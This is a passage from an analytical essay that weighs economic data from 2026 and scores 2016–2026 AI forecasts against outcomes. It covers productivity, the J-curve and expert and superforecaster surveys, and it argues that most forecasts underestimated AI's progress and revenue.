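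*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses similar release dates to study the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail after temporary shocks pass. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but the paper's four estimates fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points in three-day windows around AI news. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch regard the rest as a puzzle. Anyone who takes high real rates as a sign that investors expect transformative AI has to explain why these estimates fell when the models were released.

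Market prices may not be an independent check on media hype, because investors also read the news. In February 2026 Citrini published an essay, written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI destroys white-collar jobs and consumer spending. Share prices fell, reportedly because of the essay. In the Mercatus interview, Halperin took the episode as a remarkable example of how forward-looking markets are. It could equally show investors reacting to a vivid story that contained no new facts.

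### One quarter, two headlines

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised figure in aktiencheck.de's *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026). Axios called the pace "rapid". The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% from a year earlier in the same quarter, which was at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. A reporter could accurately describe that quarter as a boom or as a period of weak productivity growth.

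Axios attributed the upward revision partly to business investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody does anything useful with it, so growth from such investment does not show that AI is making the economy more productive.

Even without that problem, one quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. Suppose the economy's underlying growth is either 2% or 4%, and quarterly figures typically differ from it by 2.5 points. A figure of 4.3% is only 1.5 times as likely if underlying growth is 4% as it is if underlying growth is 2%. Someone who gave the faster rate a 10% chance should raise that to 14%. If growth averaged 4.3% for eight quarters, that average would be about 28 times as likely under the faster rate, and the chance would rise to 76%. One quarter at 4.3% is enough to rule out underlying growth of 30%, so quarterly figures can rule out explosive growth much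 sooner than they can confirm a modest acceleration.

In the last US productivity boom, which began in the mid-1990s and lasted about eight years, output per hour grew by 3.6% a year, compared with an ordinary rate of 1.7% (Klein, 2026). The 2.1% reported for late 2026 is much closer to the ordinary rate, and even the boom fell far short of an industrial revolution.

Labour's share of income has fallen, the direction Nordhaus's test predicts. The International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Half is only a round number, however, and at the pace Nordhaus measured after 2000, a fall from a half to a fifth would take more than 60 years. Nordhaus also warned that the income left after paying workers includes housing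 and depreciation, so AI need not be the cause of the fall.

Evidence on whether AI is reducing employment among young workers is mixed. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. AI may be reducing opportunities for beginners in some jobs, but a general economic slowdown could explain part of the pattern.

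### The productivity J-curve

Weak productivity figures might understate progress. Companies that adopt a powerful technology have to retrain staff, reorganise work and write software, and statisticians count much of this effort as a cost without counting what it creates. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern called the *productivity J-curve* after its shape.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity drops by 5%. When the redesign is finished, the five return to their jobs and the 100 workers make 110 units a day. Measured productivity has then risen 16% from its low point, although the new method is only 10% better than the old one. The productivity figures therefore understate the company's progress during the redesign and overstate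 it afterward.

In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that the US was entering the "harvest phase" of the curve. The headline added "after doubling in 2025", which sounds as if productivity itself had doubled, but only its growth rate can have done so. If growth rose from 1.5% to 3%, for example, output per hour after a year would be only about 1.5% higher than at the old rate. As of July, the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs saw no break in productivity growth from recent levels.

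The J-curve is hard to refute with productivity figures alone, because an economy in the dip can look just like one in which AI is useless. If the J-curve is right, companies should spend heavily on software and reorganisation during the dip. The lab's figures on software fit this, but companies can also waste money on software, so only a later rise in output can show that the spending was a good investment.

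### Capable AI without visible disruption

The writer Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. Hanania thinks the first has clearly been correct, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling: "Where is the growth? The job loss?"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. A hospital, for example, might have a system that diagnoses well and still need years to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for errors. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

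Other people expect the effects to lag and then arrive quickly, both because of the J-curve and because the work AI can't yet do limits how much it speeds up a project. If AI does its share of the work instantly, automating half of a project makes it twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Most of the speedup comes from the last few tasks, so the economy could change little while AI becomes very capable, and then change abruptly.

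That argument holds only if AI masters the last tasks soon after the rest. If those last tasks are open-ended, or people insist on doing them themselves, the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe could hold back the economy for many years. Slow growth today is consistent with both views, so it should not make forecasters much more confident in either.

Companies that adopted AI early offer a better test than national statistics. If organisational change limits how fast AI raises productivity, their output per worker should rise gradually as they learn to use each new system. If the obstacle is a few tasks that have not yet been automated, output per worker should jump at the companies that automate them first, probably well before the effect is visible in national growth.

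## Forecasts from 2022 to 2026 scored against what happened

By late 2026, AI's abilities and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than most forecasters expected. These forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on economic growth and employment by then. If hype had inflated forecasts of AI, most of them should have been too high.

Hype therefore did not make these forecasts of ability and revenue too high overall, though they might have been even lower without it.

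### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table gives *annualised* revenue, which is a company's recent sales projected over a full year.

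| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
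| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about AI's progress on it. He expected a score of 32% at the end of 2026 and above 90% in about 2030, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025.

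According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This ranking is Todd's judgment of forecasts he selected, since the groups did not all answer the same questions.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes them look too low. In October, we can already tell that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low if AI has passed it, but we can't yet tell whether it was too high. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. But early scoring can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, and the forecast about work tasks was scored after its deadline.

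The evidence from LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, is weaker. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected a top score of 14% on its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, but a commenter pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15. With so few, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, but the result does not firmly show that AI reached the score they forecast for 2030 five years early.

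### A famous mathematics problem, 28 years early

AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

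In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues had put such a solution 27 years away, in about 2050. The expected date therefore moved later during a year of rapid progress, unless the two figures come from different calculations.

The researchers could have given a median of 2054 and still thought 2026 was possible. In 2023 their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at *every* task by 2027. Those tasks would include solving open mathematics problems, so a consistent forecaster would have given a solution by 2027 at least a 10% chance. On that reading, the researchers were surprised by something they had considered unlikely but possible.

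Todd did no better, giving a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

The researchers who answered may not have been the best informed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, about 10% responded, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts samples from. But Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about their field.

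### Forecasts made just before ChatGPT

AI Impacts ran an earlier survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded that survey's forecasts for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay, along with 2016 forecasts for the same milestones.

The 2016 forecasts showed no consistent bias. AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median forecast and six later, or not yet. The 2022 forecasts did much worse, as AI had reached nine milestones early and none late. ChatGPT alone met five of them within about three months of the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

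The score of nine early and none late exaggerates the bias. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, and the earliest date in the 2022 list was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. Three of the nine had already been reached before the survey began. AI had mastered poker in 2019, for example, but the researchers expected that to happen in 2027. In those three cases, the researchers either did not know or did not believe what AI could already do.

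But the size of the errors is still evidence. Eight of the nine milestones arrived so early that the researchers had given each less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. If their probabilities had been right, about three of the 32 milestones at most should have arrived that early. The eight early arrivals were not independent, since a single product accounted for five of them.

A tournament held between June and October 2022 supports the same conclusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve, on subjects from nuclear weapons to AI. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in each subject. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the AI results that occurred.

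| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same general improvement in language models drove all four results, so they were not independent. If they had been, the experts' probabilities would make the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. If they were completely dependent, they would count as one event to which superforecasters gave about a 10% chance, and good forecasters regularly see such events happen.

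Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in two green technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Whatever made the AI forecasts too low did not affect the green technology forecasts in the same way.

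### A survey scored at its deadline

At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project after the deadline, so overestimates had as much chance to show up as underestimates.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
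| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's benchmark forecasts were nearly right. The group expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, forecasting some months later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The information available at the time was therefore enough to make good forecasts.

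AI Digest recruited most participants through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. If hype inflates forecasts, these people should have been especially vulnerable to it. But they overestimated only one of the five benchmarks, by seven points, and expected barely half the revenue the companies earned.

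Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting point. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level, which would have been about $22 billion from the correct start. The companies' revenue actually grew to about 4.8 times its starting level. In proportional terms, the outdated starting point accounts for almost half of the error and unexpectedly fast growth for the rest.

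The one clear overestimate was of public concern about AI. Some participants expected job losses and safety fears to push AI to the top of Americans' worries during 2025. Epoch AI compares this to technologists' habit of overestimating how much technology matters to other people. People who read a lot about AI may also assume that everyone else does.

Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores gave little indication of who was right about the longer term. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about what the scores mean. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions likewise showed no relationship to beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100.

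### Growth and jobs

Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and most forecasters agreed. They have been right so far, since AI has not clearly changed either growth or employment.

This success is less impressive because a forecast of a small effect is hard to disprove. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. All four groups expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030 if it progresses at a moderate speed, which is too little to detect in noisy national statistics. Even in the rapid-progress scenario, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year.

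Forecasts of AI ability and revenue separated optimists from sceptics, but forecasts of growth and jobs did not, because people who expect transformation in the 2030s could also have predicted little economic change in 2026.

### Loud claims and quiet panels

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls the "loudest public predictions about AI". By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 claims, and one of those five had come true. A reader who followed only famous predictions would conclude that AI forecasts run far too high.

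| Person | Claim | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Jobs | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Ability | Came true |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Use | Missed |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Ability | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Use | Missed |

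Only one of the high-profile predictions came true, the Olympiad result. The superforecaster panel had given it a 2.3% chance, so the result counts as a failure for the panel.

The website and the panels reach opposite conclusions largely because they select forecasts differently. Suppose nine people predict when AI will pass a certain test, and they say 2025, 2026, 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2040 and 2050. AI passes it in 2028. A survey that uses the median, 2032, would correctly report that the group's forecast was four years too late. A website that logs only the two earliest predictions, 2025 and 2026, would also be correct to report that both were too early.

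The contrast is stronger because the predictions have different deadlines. At the start of 2027, only those for 2025 and 2026 would have come due. Cautious predictions take longer to be proven wrong. For example, Yann LeCun's claim that human-level AI is a decade away is still open on the Ledger.

The Ledger also grades claims as hits or misses, so a promise that comes true six months late counts as a miss, just like one that never does. Todd measures delays instead, which is partly why he finds company leaders only slightly too optimistic. The Ledger's results also point to too much optimism among these leaders, since three of its four misses came from the heads of AI companies.

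Three of the misses also concern jobs or the use of AI, where effects have been slow. Hinton had said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The Ledger graded this prediction by the number of American radiologists, which grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes the advice about training, but it doesn't measure how well AI reads scans.

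Five claims are too few to estimate how often bold predictions come true. Even if they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for one success in five would run from below 1% to 72%. A newspaper that covers the boldest claims selects them in much the same way as the Ledger, so its readers may conclude that AI constantly disappoints even while it is progressing faster than the typical expert forecast.

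### How the wording changes the answer

Some apparent errors depend on how a survey words its question. In all four AI Impacts surveys, researchers expected machines to master every *task* decades before every *occupation*. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%. Figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth come from Portfolio.

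| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for machines doing all tasks moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, to 2042. In every survey, the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations was about three times as large as that shift, or larger. If machines can do everything by 2040, the 2024 survey will have been two years too late on tasks and 58 years too late on occupations, so how accurate it looks in the news will depend on which question a reporter quotes.

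In the 2023 survey, asking researchers for a date instead of a probability cut the expected wait for machines that can do every task from 34 years to 17. The same difference appears for narrower tasks. Alexander notes that in the 2016 survey, researchers asked for a date gave AI a 50% chance of doing a certain kind of image classification by 2020, while those asked for the probability by 2026 also answered 50%. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

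A third method used the researchers' estimates of how far their own area had come towards human-level performance. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct questions about tasks and 93 from those about occupations.

Lay people's answers can vary much more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million between two versions of the question, one of which gave the odds of other rare events as examples.

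Analysing a survey also takes judgment, both in fitting a curve to each person's few answers and in combining the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). For example, if five people put the chance of AI reaching some level by 2040 at 90%, 60%, 20%, 5% and 5%, the mean is 36% but the median is 20%.

A summary can also change the meaning of a correct number. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average expert answered 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. The two can differ greatly, because someone who sees a 30% chance of rapid progress might expect almost no one on the panel to say it had happened.

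Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a related complaint about a later LEAP survey, objecting to the word "bullish" as a description of superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

Question wording cannot explain all of the low forecasts. People underestimated AI whether they were asked for years, test scores, probabilities or sums of money, and it is unlikely that every format pushed their answers in the same direction.

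### Why so many forecasts were too low

Many forecasters seem to have relied on an old trend. In April and May 2026, LEAP members predicted the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had published a year earlier. At the pace Greenblatt measured for 2025, a doubling every 135 days, the record would have reached about 5.6 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a version of Anthropic's Mythos.

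Todd made the same choice deliberately by forecasting halfway between the slower and faster trends. These forecasts were reasonable in early 2025 and would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

Forecasters can also misread the scale. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, so the *odds* of a correct answer grow more steadily than the score. On FrontierMath, the rise from 2% to 40.7% during 2025 multiplied those odds by 34. Another 34-fold increase would have brought the score to 96% by the end of 2026, close to the 94% that AI reached in September. A forecaster who assumed that the odds would keep growing at the same rate could therefore have predicted the apparent leap.

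That calculation depends heavily on its starting point. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% around the time the 2025 survey opened. From there, the odds only doubled during 2025, and another year at that rate would have brought the score to 60%. Measured this way, progress did speed up a lot in 2026.

Alexander suggests that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and repeat it whenever someone asks, rather than extrapolating. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if researchers had simply repeated the same number. The habit did little harm in 2016, when the typical number happened to be about right. It could also explain why forecasts put the solution of a famous mathematics problem almost 30 years away in both 2023 and 2024.

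The choice of questions also affects how much underestimation a scorecard shows. Organisers like benchmarks with clear answers, and AI companies train their models hardest on similar tasks. Other tasks took longer than expected. In 2016 researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022 and to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020, but neither had happened when Alexander graded the forecasts. A scorecard made up of robotics and computer games would have shown less underestimation. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the underestimation of revenue, which depends on customers.

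A real acceleration in AI progress would have made even careful forecasts too low. Epoch AI's estimate that the pace nearly doubled after spring 2024 supports this explanation for forecasts made before then. The explanation is weaker for forecasts made in 2026, when the faster trend was well known. Even then, some forecasters who followed the field closely were too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) predicted the year's time horizons in mid-January, and by early March its forecast already looked clearly too low.

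Sceptical news coverage could also have contributed to the 2022 forecasts being too low. In the year before them, the American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied contained more disappointment than hype. But researchers and superforecasters can reach low estimates without relying on newspapers, and forecasts were still too low after ChatGPT made the coverage far more excited. By Todd's account, superforecasters also did about as badly as the public, although they research their questions carefully. If sceptical articles were the main cause, the public should probably have done worse, since it has fewer other sources.

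These data do not isolate the effect of sceptical coverage. The published results do not link people's forecasts to what they had read, and new articles, models and trend data all appeared in the same months. A panel such as LEAP could measure this effect by sending a random half of its members a sceptical article with no new facts about AI's abilities, then comparing the two halves' forecasts of the same benchmark.
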